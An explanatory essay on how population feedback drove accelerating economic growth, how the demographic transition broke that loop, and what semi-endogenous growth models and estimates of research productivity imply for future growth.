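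Errors in neighbouring periods resemble each other, a problem called serial correlation. The usual measure, the Durbin–Watson statistic, is close to 2 when successive errors are unrelated, but here it is 1.10. The 37 periods therefore contain less independent evidence than 37 unrelated periods would, and the straight line may be the wrong shape. Kremer suspected a break around 200 BCE. Allowing for that and another break in 1970 raised the statistic to 1.73 for the years between them. When he reran the test on 11 periods of nearly equal length since 200 BCE, the statistic was 2.42, with no sign of serial correlation, and the coefficient was still clearly positive.

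Garfinkel objected that the regression shows only that population growth increased, which everyone knew. In a comment on *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, Roodman replied that it shows somewhat more, because a badly wrong curve leaves long runs of errors on the same side, and Kremer had checked for them. Roodman is right about the method, but Kremer's statistic of 1.10 does not clearly rule out such errors. Roodman also argued that the important question is whether the exponent B is above 0, not whether it is exactly 1. When Kremer let the data determine B, he got values from 0.91 to 1.43, depending on the weighting and on whether he included the years after 1960. Roodman's own estimate for GWP, 0.55, is lower but still well above 0.

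Kremer's method also leaves out the continuous shocks that Roodman built into his model. In histories simulated with Roodman's model, estimates of B from Kremer's method varied nearly three times as much as those from Roodman's method.

None of this shows that population caused the acceleration. Kremer acknowledged that a suitably chosen exponential function of the date could replace population in the regression. He knew of few economic variables that had followed such a path, but another factor that sped up could have produced the same pattern.

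### Five separate worlds

A better test would compare places that couldn't share ideas. Kremer used regions that rising seas had separated at the end of the last ice age, around 10,000 BCE, by flooding the land bridges between them. People in these regions then had almost no contact with one another until after Columbus. If larger populations produce more ideas, the larger regions should have advanced faster.

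Kremer had no population counts from the time of separation, so he used land area instead, assuming that population density was the same everywhere at the start. The table gives his figures for about 1500.

| Region | Land (million km²) | People (millions) | People per km² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 407 | 4.85 |
| Americas | 38 | 14 | 0.36 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.2 | 0.026 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 0.001–0.005 | 0.02–0.07 |
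| Flinders Island | under 0.01 | 0 | 0 |

Technology followed the same order as land area. The Old World was the most advanced, followed by the Americas, which had farming, cities and elaborate calendars, and then Australia, whose people were hunters and gatherers. Tasmanians lacked some Australian tools, including boomerangs, spear-throwers and stone tools with handles, and had lost the ability to make bone tools. On Flinders Island, near Tasmania, the last inhabitants died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off. By chance alone, the four inhabited regions would fall in this order one time in 24, and all five regions one time in 120.

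The model also explains why the gaps became so large. Population follows a simple hyperbola, so 1/N, where N is population in billions, falls by the same amount each year. In this model, that amount is the same in every region. Under Kremer's assumptions, the Old World's 1/N started at 388 and had to fall by about 385 to match the population of 1500. That brought it close to zero, where population would be infinite. Australia's 1/N started at about 4,230, so the same fall raised its population by only 10%.

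The numbers fit less well elsewhere. The model gives the Americas 0.056 people per square kilometre, less than a sixth of the estimate in the table. It also needs a value of δ/θ more than six times the one from the world regression. Kremer could raise the American figure to about 0.2 by assuming a larger initial world population and treating sub-Saharan Africa as a separate region. He also suggested that differences in land quality and the slow spread of ideas within regions might explain the mismatch.

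The odds of one in 120 overstate the evidence, because the test covers only five regions and historians already knew which had advanced furthest before anyone devised it. Two of the five are small islands, and without them the odds are only one in six. The regions also differed in more than size. Davidson notes that Eurasia seems to have had better plants and animals for farming than Australia, which might by itself explain why farming didn't begin in Australia as early.

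That objection doesn't explain the difference between Australia and Tasmania, since neither had farming and the missing tools didn't depend on crops or livestock. Kremer also pointed to Britain, which rising seas separated from the continent around 5500 BCE. It fell behind, and immigrants later brought farming and then metalworking. But Britain was much less isolated than the original five, so it is weaker evidence.

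Testing more regions separately would help, but Roodman concluded that the data couldn't support this for his own model. Eurasia makes up so much of the world total that studying it alone changes little, and the figures for the Americas before European contact are too few and too uncertain.

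## How the demographic transition broke the loop

Kremer's simple model assumes that extra output always leads to more people. This stopped being true in rich countries in the late nineteenth century because of the demographic transition, the fall in death rates and then in birth rates as societies grow richer. *Ecology of the Anthropocene signals hope for consciously managing the planetary ecosystem* describes how births start to fall decades after deaths do. In between, the population grows fast.

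Galor and Weil (1997) collect the figures for England in *Population, Technology, and Growth*. Life expectancy rose from 33 years in the 1740s to 40 in the 1840s, yet fertility in England and Wales didn't peak until 1871. It then fell quickly, from about 154 births a year for every 1,000 women aged 15 to 44 in the 1870s to 109 in the first decade of the twentieth century.

Even before that, population growth had stopped absorbing most of the growth in output. In Western Europe, population growth matched about two thirds of output growth between 1500 and 1820, and only the remaining third made people richer. The population share fell to 40% in 1820–70 and to 20% in 1929–90. Birth rates were still high in 1820–70, so the first drop came from faster output growth rather than smaller families.

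### A loop that ends itself

Kremer built both stages into a fuller version of his model. In the simple version, population adjusts immediately to any improvement in technology, which would require unlimited population growth. In the full version, population growth depends on income. It is negative when people are starving, reaches zero at income ȳ, rises to a maximum at a higher income y*, and then falls as income increases further.

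Income per person still depends on technology A and population N, with land's share θ measuring how much crowding hurts. In growth rates, the relationship is

growth of income per person = growth of A − θ × growth of N

Income stays constant only if population grows 1/θ times as fast as technology, or three times as fast when θ is 1/3. Technology also improves faster when there are more people, so the required population growth rate keeps rising. The table uses invented numbers, with each billion people adding 0.3 percentage points to technology's growth rate.

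| Population | Growth of technology | Population growth needed to hold income steady |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 0.15% | 0.45% |
| 1 billion | 0.3% | 0.9% |
| 2 billion | 0.6% | 1.8% |
| 3 billion | 0.9% | 2.7% |
| 4 billion | 1.2% | 3.6% |

Suppose population can never grow faster than 2% a year. Until it reaches about 2.2 billion, it can keep up with technology, but only if income creeps up, because population grows faster only when people are a little better off. Past 2.2 billion, it can't keep up at any income. With 3 billion people, income per person rises by at least 0.23% a year, and with 4 billion by at least 0.53%. Eventually income passes y* and births fall, which leaves still more of each year's output for raising incomes. If population growth has dropped to 1% by the time there are 4 billion people, income per person grows by 0.87% a year.

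Kremer used a diagram to show that the economy ends up on this path wherever it starts. Population is on the horizontal axis and income is on the vertical axis. A horizontal line at ȳ separates the incomes at which population grows from those at which it shrinks. A curve marks the combinations of population and income at which income is constant. In the simplest case, where research gets neither easier nor harder as technology advances, this curve is the graph of population growth against income turned on its side. It starts at ȳ, extends right to 2.2 billion people in the example, and then bends back.

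A small, rich population lies to the left of the curve. It grows faster than technology can support, so income falls until the economy crosses the curve. A population below the line shrinks, which leaves more land for each survivor, so income rises until the economy crosses the line. In both cases, the economy enters the region above the line and to the right of the curve, where population and income both rise, and it never leaves. Income cannot level off before reaching y*, because at any steady income between ȳ and y*, population would still be growing and technology would still be improving, which would push income up again.

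The loop therefore ends without an outside shock, because its own acceleration makes people rich enough to reach the turning point. But as Galor and Weil note, Kremer assumed that there is a turning point. He based this partly on studies that found population growth rose with income for most of history and fertility has fallen with income more recently. His equations explain why income had to reach y*, but not why people above it have fewer children. A ceiling on population growth would by itself have taken population off the hyperbola.

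Technology doesn't slow down as soon as births fall, which matters for the dates. If φ, the effect of existing technology on finding more, is 1, technology keeps speeding up for as long as population grows. If φ is below 1, Kremer still expected technology to keep speeding up for some time, because of the rapid population growth of earlier decades. In both cases, income growth should rise while population growth falls.

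Kremer tested whether the trend broke in 1970, but he had only two decades of data after that date. He found little evidence of a break when he gave longer periods more weight, but did find one when he weighted all periods equally. The break is now clear without a statistical test. His straight line through the historical data implies population growth of about 4.3% a year for today's 8.3 billion people, but the actual rate is 0.83%.

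### Two models of smaller families

In the economist Charles Jones's 2001 model, as Davidson describes it, fertility falls as income per person rises, so the transition comes once people are rich enough. The usual explanation is that parents give up wages to spend time with children, and they give up more as wages rise. Higher wages also let parents afford more children, so fertility falls only where the lost wages matter more. Jones combined this with the loop between people and ideas, and with a rising share of the population doing research around the industrial revolution.

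In Galor and Weil's model, parents respond to the speed of technical change instead of the level of income. Galor and Weil took this idea from the economist Theodore Schultz, who had studied farming. Children can learn all they need by watching their parents when methods stay the same for generations, so school adds little. But if methods keep changing, their parents' knowledge goes out of date, and children gain more from being able to judge new methods for themselves. Parents then put more into each child's education and have fewer children.

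A small example shows how this produces first a rise and then a fall in population growth. Parents divide their time between work and children, and must first earn enough to survive. Suppose that those who can afford it spend 20% of their time on children, and that a child without schooling takes up 10% of a parent's time. (Each person has only one parent in the model, so one child per parent keeps the population constant.)

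If full-time work pays 11% more than subsistence, a parent has to work 90% of the time to subsist. The remaining 10% is enough to raise one child. When better technology raises full-time pay to 25% above subsistence, a parent needs to work only 80% of the time and can raise two children, so the population doubles in a generation. Further pay rises don't change the time parents give to children. But if technology is by then changing so fast that parents also want schooling for their children, and schooling takes another 10% of a parent's time per child, each parent is back to raising one child.

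Population size triggers the change. With few people, technology improves so slowly that schooling isn't worthwhile, and the economy stays in a low-education state. With somewhat more people, a high-education economy becomes possible, but a society that starts without schooling doesn't reach it. With enough people, the low-education state disappears. Technical change makes schooling worthwhile, and educated people speed up technical change, so both rise. Galor and Weil acknowledge that this chain depends on their assumption about what makes schooling valuable. If advanced technology required schooling even when it wasn't changing, the same takeoff could happen with a constant population.

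The two models also differ in what steady growth requires after the transition. Davidson notes that Jones's model then behaves much like a semi-endogenous growth model, in which income can keep growing at a steady rate only if research effort keeps growing. In Galor and Weil's model, a constant population is enough for steady growth.

### Why births actually fell

In *Fertility and Growth*, Galor (2012) compares the explanations with the historical evidence and finds the most support for schooling. One of the models he evaluates is his own, but the evidence comes from many other researchers.

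Rising income explains the fall in births poorly in his comparison. Births began to fall in the same decade in Western European countries with very different incomes. Income per person was growing at more similar rates in those countries during the transition, from 1.0% a year in the United Kingdom to 1.6% in Germany, which fits the model based on the speed of change. Fabrice Murtin found that across countries between 1870 and 2000, higher income per worker went with higher fertility once he allowed for mortality and education. Tommy Murphy found the same link between income and fertility in France between 1876 and 1896.

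These results count against Jones's model and Kremer's turning point, but perhaps less than Galor suggests. Richer parents can afford more schooling for their children, so a comparison that holds education constant leaves out any effect that income has through schooling.

Child deaths fell before births in most rich countries, which makes lower child mortality an obvious possible cause of the fall in births. But it would slow population growth only if parents had been having extra children as insurance. Parents who want two surviving children, and expect a third of their children to die, need three births. If the deaths stop, they need two, so births fall by a third but the number of surviving children stays the same. If they had been having four births as insurance, 2.7 children would have survived on average, and dropping to two births would slow population growth.

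Whether this effect is large enough depends on the model. According to *Population aging and endogenous economic growth*, Matthias Doepke concluded from a standard model of family size that lower child mortality alone can't explain the slowdown in population growth, while Sebnem Kalemli-Ozcan showed that it might if parents are risk-averse. The history fits the mortality explanation badly. Deaths in England began to fall in the 1730s, about 140 years before the sharp fall in births, and nothing unusual happened to mortality in the 1870s. Using English data for 1861–1951, Doepke also found that the fall in child deaths alone should have increased the number of surviving children. In France and the United States, fertility fell without an earlier fall in child mortality.

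In England, schooling rose at the right time to explain the fall in births. People born there in 1801–05 averaged 2.3 years of school, those born in 1852–56 averaged 5.2, and those born around 1900 averaged 9.1. The most convincing test Galor cites comes from the American South, where a campaign around 1910 got rid of hookworm, a parasite that keeps children from learning. Hookworm rarely killed and hardly affected adults, so its disappearance made schooling more worthwhile and changed little else. Hoyt Bleakley and Fabian Lange found that births fell as a result.

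That shows parents can respond in this way, but not that they did so across Europe in the 1870s. Smaller families also led to more education. In 26 English parishes between 1580 and 1871, each additional sibling made a child less likely to be literate. *Education rather than age structure brings demographic dividend* cites studies of Prussia and Ireland in which education and falling fertility each caused the other.

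Women's wages probably added to the effect. Galor and Weil argued in an earlier model that machines raised the value of mental work compared with physical strength, and so raised women's pay relative to men's. Higher pay for either parent lets a family afford more children, but higher pay for women also makes children cost more, because women do most of the work of raising them. In 1840 the literacy rate of English women was 76% of men's, and by 1900 the two were equal. Studies linked fewer births to a narrower wage gap between men and women in Sweden, and to a narrower literacy gap in France. Galor gives little weight to the idea that births fell because people stopped needing children to support them in old age. Other ways of providing for old age existed well before births fell, and wealthier people, who needed such support least, had more surviving children.

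France does not fit this explanation well, because births there began falling decades before the 1870s, and so before the later phase of industrialisation that is supposed to have made schooling valuable. The shared timing of the decline in the rest of Western Europe is also hard to explain this way. Galor uses it as evidence against the income explanation, because incomes differed so much between these countries, but their need for educated workers presumably differed too. New attitudes to family size, spreading from one country to the next, could more easily explain the shared timing.

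Many demographers emphasise attitudes. *Forecasting Africa's fertility decline by female education groups* reports that there is still no consensus on what drives the transition. The main candidates it lists, which can work together, are changes in ideas, social and economic change, and family planning programmes. The demographer Ansley Coale argued in 1973 that one of several preconditions for lasting fertility decline is that couples regard the number of their children as something to decide. Education is linked to lower fertility in nearly every country, but *Human fertility in relation to education, economy, religion, contraception, and family planning* notes that nobody knows precisely how longer schooling leads to smaller families.

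Whichever explanation is right, the loop broke because richer societies no longer turned their extra output into extra people.

### How the argument reached debates about AI

For a long time, mainly growth theorists and demographers discussed this. It reached a wider audience in 2019, when the blogger Scott Alexander argued in an essay that the demographic transition had cancelled the singularity. He credited most of the essay's good ideas to a conversation with Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher.

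Alexander started from the doomsday formula and plotted the doubling times of world output, which shrank towards zero until about 1960 and then stopped shrinking. He attributed this to societies losing the ability to turn wealth into researchers. Extra output used to support more people, and so more inventors, but after the industrial revolution more of it bought machines such as tractors, which can replace many farm workers but can't invent better tractors. He added that AI might restore the link between wealth and research if money could buy machines that do research.

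Alexander's graph measured time in years before 2020 on a logarithmic scale, which stretches out the most recent decades. A reader immediately objected that counting back from 2100 instead brings the last points close to a straight line. Alexander replied with a graph by Christiano that plots doubling times against the size of the economy. That graph doesn't depend on a reference date and still shows the break.

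Christiano's account of the industrial revolution resembles Kremer's full model. He suggested that incomes had to rise because technology began to improve faster than population could grow. This overstates the history, because European populations were growing far more slowly than the biological limit. Britain's population grew by only 0.7% a year between 1700 and 1820, and Galor and Weil note that poor countries have since had population growth rates far above any that Europe ever reached. Kremer's model doesn't depend on population growing at that limit, because income in it starts to rise slowly long before population growth reaches its maximum.

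In 2021, Davidson made a more careful economic version of the argument. He asked whether population is still an accumulable input, meaning one that rises with output. He found that it is not, because higher output in developed countries has gone with lower fertility since about 1880. Output now leads to richer and better-educated people instead of more people, and the other accumulable inputs, capital and technology, aren't enough to make growth accelerate. Davidson dates the break to 1880 because he looks at the frontier countries, while Alexander's date of 1960 is for the world as a whole. Alexander also thought that Britain had left its own curve earlier, by about 1900.

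### Whether the dates fit

The two dates are eighty years apart, and productivity growth at the frontier slowed even later. If a single cause produced all these effects, some of them came after long delays, and the account is convincing only if it explains those delays.

The demographic transition most directly explains the peak in world population growth in the 1960s, because lower fertility brought the growth rate down. The peak came long after 1880 because the transition reached some regions much later than others. Population growth fell in Europe and North America towards the end of the nineteenth century, but it did not fall in poorer regions until well into the second half of the twentieth (Galor 2010, *Unified Growth Theory and Comparative Development*). Meanwhile, death rates in the poorer regions dropped, and for a few decades this outweighed the fall in births elsewhere.

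This also explains why world population growth rose above its long-run trend just before it fell. Kremer's trend line gives 1.6% a year for 1960, and the actual rate was 2.0%. Much of that growth was in countries that had imported modern medicine while still poor, so their populations were growing for reasons that had little to do with their own output. The link between output and population had already weakened in poor countries too, so the old loop only partly explains the 1960s peak.

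Frontier income is harder for the theory to explain. Davidson says that the theory predicts an end to acceleration shortly after 1880, and that growth did stop rising around 1900. But a twenty-year lag seems too short, because the smaller generations born after 1880 only began to reach working age in 1900, and in Kremer's model technology should keep accelerating for a while after births fall. Ideas also cross borders, and world population growth kept rising until the 1960s.

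A defender of the account has two replies. First, most of the people added in the twentieth century lived in places with few schools and no laboratories, so the supply of inventors may have depended mainly on the countries where births had already fallen. Second, the acceleration may have ended some decades after 1900, which would fit the expected lags better. American income per person grew fastest in 1950–73, and the two world wars and the depression before that make it hard to tell when the acceleration ended. These replies make the account plausible but also harder to disprove.

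The demographic transition can't explain most of the slowdown in frontier productivity growth after 1973. Kremer suggested that slower population growth might help to explain it. If φ is below 1, the growth rate of technology eventually becomes proportional to that of population, so slower population growth should slow technology too. But world population growth fell by only a tenth between the 1960s and the 1980s, while the growth of American output per hour fell by about half.

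The productivity slowdown also came too quickly for the demographic transition to explain it. In Kremer's illustration, technology grows by 2% a year and φ is 0.4. The gap between technology growth and its new long-run rate then shrinks by only about 1.2% a year, so half of the adjustment takes nearly sixty years. The actual slowdown came within a few years, just as the large generation born after the Second World War was entering the American workforce and the supply of potential researchers was growing unusually fast. Slowing population growth also can't explain why productivity growth sped up again for a decade after 1995. The demographic transition may well hold back productivity growth over the long run, but something else must have caused the sudden drop.

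### Fertility below replacement

In Kremer's diagram, slower population growth is enough to break the loop. Births have since fallen much further than that requires. *Two universal pathways in demographic transition* distinguishes a first transition, in which fertility falls to the replacement level of about two children per woman, from a second, in which it falls below that level. The second is associated with later and fewer marriages, longer education and greater economic independence for women.

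Average world fertility fell from 3.3 births per woman in 1990 to 2.3 in 2024, according to IISD's *Global Population to Peak This Century*. More than half of all countries are below 2.1, roughly the level that keeps a population constant when few children die. A quarter of the world's people live in a country whose population has peaked.

Forecasters have repeatedly lowered their population projections. The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* projected 10.2 billion people for 2100, 700 million fewer than the UN had expected a decade earlier. It also put the chance that world population will peak this century at 80%, up from about 30% ten years before.

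The economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick think even this is too high. Their paper "Terra Incognita" finds that world fertility has now dropped below replacement and projects that world population will peak in 2056, about three decades before the UN's date (reported in Aris (2026), *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time*). Population would keep growing until then because the large generations already born are still having children.

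The models allow for a shrinking population but offer little guidance on how long the decline would last. In Kremer's model, if population growth stays negative at high incomes, population falls towards zero whatever the value of φ. Galor and Weil's model limits such a decline, because fewer people would mean slower technical change, which would make schooling less valuable and lead parents to have more children again. Productivity growth at the frontier has been slower for most of the past fifty years than it was before 1973, but births have so far kept falling.

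## Why income per person kept growing without the loop

Income per person in the United States has grown by roughly 2% a year for 150 years, according to *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026). Most of that growth came after higher output had stopped leading to larger populations in richer societies. The loop made growth accelerate, but steady growth only requires the number of people looking for ideas to keep increasing, whether or not rising output causes that increase.

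Economists call this theory semi-endogenous growth. It is endogenous because technology in these models comes from research, and only "semi" because long-run growth depends on population growth, which the models usually take as given. Because ideas are nonrival, a growing research effort can keep raising everyone's income.

### Steady growth from a growing research effort

With research effort R in place of population, the ideas production function gives

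growth rate of A = δR^λ / A^(1−φ)

If φ is below 1, the top of the fraction rises as more people do research, and the bottom rises as technology advances. The growth rate is steady only when both rise equally fast. If research effort grows at a rate n, the top grows at λn and the bottom at (1−φ) times the growth rate of A, so

steady growth rate of A = λn/(1−φ)

Technology's growth rate tends towards this rate. If technology grows faster, the bottom of the fraction grows faster than the top and growth slows; if it grows more slowly, growth speeds up. A one-off increase in the number of researchers therefore raises growth for a while before it returns to its old rate, but technology remains permanently more advanced than it would have been.

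Kremer gave an example with φ = 2/5, λ = 6/5 and research effort growing with population at 1% a year. Technology then grows at 1.2 × 1% / 0.6, or 2% a year. Population growth also reduces land per person, which lowers income growth by a third of a percentage point if land's share in production is a third. Income per person therefore grows about 1.7% a year, close to the American average.

The match doesn't test the theory, because Kremer chose the values to produce it. To get 2% technology growth from 1% population growth, λ has to be twice 1−φ. He also wanted the growth exponent for earlier history, λ − θ(1−φ), to equal 1 with a land share θ of a third. Only λ = 1.2 and 1−φ = 0.6 meet both conditions. But the example does show that the same research equation can produce accelerating growth while output determines population, and steady growth once it no longer does.

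If φ is 1, the bottom of the fraction is zero, and growth depends on the number of researchers instead of how fast that number grows. A constant number of researchers is then enough for steady growth, and a growing number should make growth accelerate. Models with this property are called fully endogenous, and the best known is Paul Romer's 1990 model, which helped win him a Nobel Prize. Charles Jones objected in the 1990s that the number of researchers had risen for decades without growth accelerating.

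Kremer thought φ could not be above 1 either. Growth in income per person rose from 0.5% to 2% a year over the nineteenth century. If φ were above 1, growth should have risen by even more in the twentieth century, to over 3.5% a year, but it never reached that rate.

### How much harder ideas have become to find

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) provides the main evidence that φ is below 1. It defines research productivity as the growth rate of a technology divided by the number of researchers working on it. It counts researchers by dividing research spending by the wages of skilled workers, so that higher pay alone does not look like more research. If φ and λ are both 1, research productivity should stay constant.

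"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" looks at individual products and firms as well as the whole economy, because a national total can mislead. Research productivity might seem to fall only because the same number of researchers is spread over more products.

The table combines their findings with the estimates of 1−φ reported in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (Jones 2022). Their findings are as summarised in Chicago Booth's *Economy-Boosting Ideas Are Increasingly Hard to Find* and NBER's *Bang for the R&D Buck Is in a Long, Steady Decline*. The estimates of 1−φ assume that λ is 1.

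| | Growth of the technology | Increase in research effort | 1−φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chips, since 1971 | 35% a year | 18-fold | 0.2 |
| Corn and soybeans, since 1969 | about 1.5% a year | almost 24-fold | 6–7 |
| US economy, since the 1930s | stable or falling | more than 20-fold | 3 |

For chips, technology is measured by the number of transistors per chip, which doubled about every two years (Moore's law). If φ had been 1, eighteen times the research would have produced eighteen times the growth rate. For crops, technology is measured by yield per acre. Research on cotton and wheat grew by a factor of six to ten, less than research on corn and soybeans.

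Bloom and colleagues found more mixed results in medicine, where they compared new drug approvals with drug companies' research spending, and years of life saved from cancer and heart disease with the number of medical studies. Research productivity in cancer rose for about a decade from the mid-1970s before it fell. For the economy as a whole, they calculated that the United States has to double its research effort every 13 years to keep income per person growing at the same rate.

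Research productivity and φ measure different things, as the chip figures show. Research productivity in chips fell by 6.8% a year, faster than in crops, but chips also improved far faster. Rearranging the steady-growth formula gives

1−φ = λ × growth of research effort / growth of technology

For chips this is 6.8 / 35, or about 0.2. Each time chip density doubled, chip makers needed only about 15% more researchers (2^0.2 = 1.15) to keep it growing at the same rate. In the whole economy, where 1−φ is 3, each doubling of technology multiplies the research needed to maintain the same growth rate by eight.

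When the working paper came out, Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* questioned why constant percentage growth should be the standard. If each researcher adds a fixed amount to technology, the percentage gain shrinks as technology advances, and calling this "harder" may be misleading. The objection holds for chips but not for the whole economy. For chips, φ is 0.8, and any φ above 0 means that each researcher adds more in absolute terms than before. For the whole economy, φ is about −2, so even the absolute gain from each researcher has shrunk.

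### Where American growth came from

Jones's accounting for the United States shows that population growth did not produce most of the growth in income per person since 1950, even if growth depends on population in the long run.

| Source of growth in income per person | Percentage points a year |
|---|---|
| More schooling | 0.5 |
| More of the population in work | 0.2 |
| Better use of people's talents | 0.3 |
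| More of the workforce in research | 0.7 |
| Population growth | 0.3 |
| Total | 2.0 |

Average schooling rose from 4 years in 1900 to 13 by the end of the century, or a little under a year per decade. Another year of school raises earnings by 5% to 7%, so schooling added about 0.5% a year to income per person. The share of the population in work rose from about 55% to 62%, largely because more women took jobs. Capital grew in line with output and contributed nothing extra.

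Jones's figure for talent, a provisional 0.3 points, is much less certain. It comes from a study of how falling discrimination against women and Black Americans let more people into jobs they were good at. Another study found that American manufacturing had become worse at putting workers and capital where they were most productive, though much of that apparent decline may be measurement error.

The remaining 1 percentage point a year came from new ideas. Jones set λ/(1−φ) to a third, so research effort has to grow by 3% a year for ideas to add 1 point. Workforce growth of about 1% a year accounts for a third of a point. He attributed the other two thirds of a point to a rising share of workers in research.

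This last step is the weakest. Jones did not observe the growth of the research share independently, and different assumptions would fit equally well. If λ/(1−φ) were a half, population growth and the rising research share would each have added half a point. In Kremer's example λ/(1−φ) is 2, so population growth alone would have added 2 points, twice the contribution of all new ideas in Jones's accounting. Kremer's example therefore doesn't fit that accounting, although it produces a realistic growth rate.

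Growth could be steady even though most of it came from sources that can't last. In the formula, steady growth requires research effort to grow at a steady rate, whether because the population grows or because a larger share of people work in research.

### Slower growth ahead

The research share can't exceed 100%, and people can't spend their whole lives in school. Once population growth is the only source of growth left, income per person would grow by 0.3% a year on Jones's figures, doubling in about 230 years instead of 35.

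Some of these sources are already weakening. Americans born in the 1970s had almost 14 years of schooling, twice as many as those born in the 1880s, but later generations seem to be getting slightly less. The number of researchers is also growing more slowly, as the table shows.

| Growth of research employment, % a year | Before 2003 | 2003–2018 |
|---|---|---|
| United States (from 1981) | 3.4 | 2.1 |
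| OECD, a group of mostly rich countries (from 1981) | 4.1 | 2.8 |
| OECD, China and Russia (from 1991) | 3.2 | 3.0 |

China's new researchers offset most of the slowdown in the last row. It is unclear how much they should count, because some of their work helps China catch up and doesn't advance the frontier.

How quickly growth would fall depends on φ. Jones considered an economy in which technology grows by 2% a year but the steady rate is only 1%. Half of the adjustment takes 14 years if 1−φ is 3, but about 200 years if 1−φ is 0.2, as it is for chips.

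It is unclear from this when growth will slow. Jones thinks the temporary sources of growth could last another 50 or even 100 years. By the OECD's count, fewer than 10 million of the world's more than 7 billion people work in research, or only one or two in a thousand. If that share grew by 2% a year, it would take about 175 years to reach 5% of the population.

Many talented people also never get the chance to do research. As China, India and other countries grow richer, the number of researchers could rise threefold or even sevenfold. With λ/(1−φ) at a third, this would eventually make incomes 44% or 91% higher. If half the effect came within a century, growth would be 0.2 to 0.4 points a year higher over that century. Women made up less than 3% of American inventors in 1976 and still less than 12% in 2016. Jones cites an estimate that removing the barriers they face could add up to 0.3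 points a year to growth over the next century. Machines that do research could also make up for the missing researchers.

These possibilities could delay the slowdown for a long time, but the gains from more schooling and better use of talent eventually run out too. In principle, researchers could keep getting better even if their number stops growing. Jones argues that this would produce steady growth only if a child whose parents had twice the skills learned twice as much from each hour at school, and there is essentially no evidence of this.

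### Growth with a shrinking population

The forecast of 0.3% assumes that population keeps growing by 1% a year, but world population may start to shrink this century. Jones (2022), in *The End of Economic Growth?*, worked out that if population then keeps shrinking, growth stops and income per person approaches a ceiling.

The reason is easiest to see in a fully endogenous model, where φ is 1 and everyone does some research. Technology's growth rate is then proportional to population. If population falls by 1% a year, so does the growth rate, from 1% in the first year to 0.99% in the next, and so on. Total future growth is finite, and in this case it makes people about 2.7 (e) times richer. With φ below 1, the growth rate falls faster because ideas also keep getting harder to find.

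The table applies Jones's formulas to an economy that starts with 1% growth in income per person and a population shrinking by 1% a year. Income starts at 1, and λ is 1.

| Years from now | Population left | Growth, φ = 1 | Income, φ = 1 | Growth, φ = −2 | Income, φ = −2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 61% | 0.61% | 1.48 | 0.28% | 1.30 |
| 100 | 37% | 0.37% | 1.88 | 0.13% | 1.43 |
| 200 | 14% | 0.14% | 2.37 | 0.04% | 1.53 |
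| Eventually | 0 | 0 | 2.72 | 0 | 1.59 |

Income levels off because population shrinks, not because it is small. If φ were −2, income would never quite reach 1.59 with a shrinking population, but with a constant one it would reach that level after a century and keep rising, though ever more slowly.

A shrinking population could also make people richer temporarily, by leaving more machines and buildings for each person. The effect wouldn't last because capital wears out by 3% to 5% a year or more, several times faster than population is likely to fall. Jones also found that if population shrinks for long enough before a government acts to raise births, even the best policy from then on may not restore growth.

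Both types of model have a ceiling, and that matters more than its exact level. Both also assume that the same share of people always does research and that the population never stops falling. A rising research share could delay the effect for decades, and nobody has observed a long fall in the combined population of all the countries that produce ideas.

### Whether ideas are really harder to find

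Bloom and colleagues compared research with growth and did not count the ideas in between. In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) used patents to separate the step from research to ideas from the step from ideas to growth. They followed the patents of all American firms over 45 years and measured how much research it took to produce a patent and how much a firm's productivity grew as its patents increased.

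Firms produced more patents for a given amount of research than before, and the link between patent growth and productivity growth stayed fairly steady. But at a given rate of patent growth, the average firm grew more slowly than it used to. So Fort and colleagues conclude that something other than a shortage of ideas is holding back growth.

One objection is that firms may now patent smaller ideas. The steady link between a firm's patents and its productivity counts against this, since a surge in trivial patents should have weakened it. But a firm's own productivity doesn't measure how much its ideas help other firms. If a typical patent now gives other firms less to build on, the link could hold steady while all firms grow more slowly at a given rate of patenting. Fort and colleagues found this slower growth.

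If they are right, estimates of φ from the whole economy combine the difficulty of finding ideas with the difficulty of turning them into growth. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* suggests that ideas may have become harder to sell. Economic Innovation Group's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* points out that more researchers would then help less than the semi-endogenous formula implies. But the United States still does far more research than it used to without any faster productivity growth, which is the fact Bloom and colleagues started from.

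Economists including Pietro Peretto, Alwyn Young and Peter Howitt explain that fact without assuming that ideas get harder to find. In their models, a larger population creates more products, and researchers spread out across them. Suppose 1,000 researchers work on 10 products, and the population doubles. There are now 2,000 researchers and 20 products, but still 100 researchers per product, so each product improves as fast as before and growth doesn't change. A constant population is enough for steady growth, because φ is 1 for each product.

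These models imply that research productivity within a product should stay constant. The studies of chips and crops, which were partly meant to test this, found large falls. That is strong evidence against the models, at least for those products.

Other estimates fit them better. *Artificial Intelligence and the Discovery of New Ideas* (Almeida, Naudé and Sequeira, 2024) describes a study by James Ang and Jakob Madsen of 26 countries between 1870 and 2010. Ang and Madsen allowed for the spread of research over more products, using population as a proxy for the number of products, and estimated φ at 0.98. Leonardo Klüppel and Anne Marie Knott estimated φ at between 1.02 and 1.24. They agreed that research productivity had fallen in the whole economy, but suspected that firms had become worse at managing research.

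The upper end of Klüppel and Knott's range is hard to believe for a whole economy. With φ at 1.24 and a constant research effort, 2% growth would rise to nearly 4% in a century and become infinite in about two centuries. With φ at 1.02, it would rise only to about 2.1% in a century, a change too small to distinguish from steady growth.

### The conflict over φ

Much of the disagreement over 1−φ is about what counts as research. Technology growth is similar in most of these studies, so the estimate depends mainly on how fast research effort grew. Kremer assumed that research effort grew with population, at 1% a year, and got 0.6. *The Future of U.S. Economic Growth* (Fernald and Jones, 2014) used measured research, which grew by 4.2% a year while technology grew by 1.61%. If λ is 1, this makes 1−φ about 2.6, near the estimate of 3 from Bloom and colleagues. Ang and Madsen divided research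 by the number of products. Effort per product hardly grew, so their estimate was near zero.

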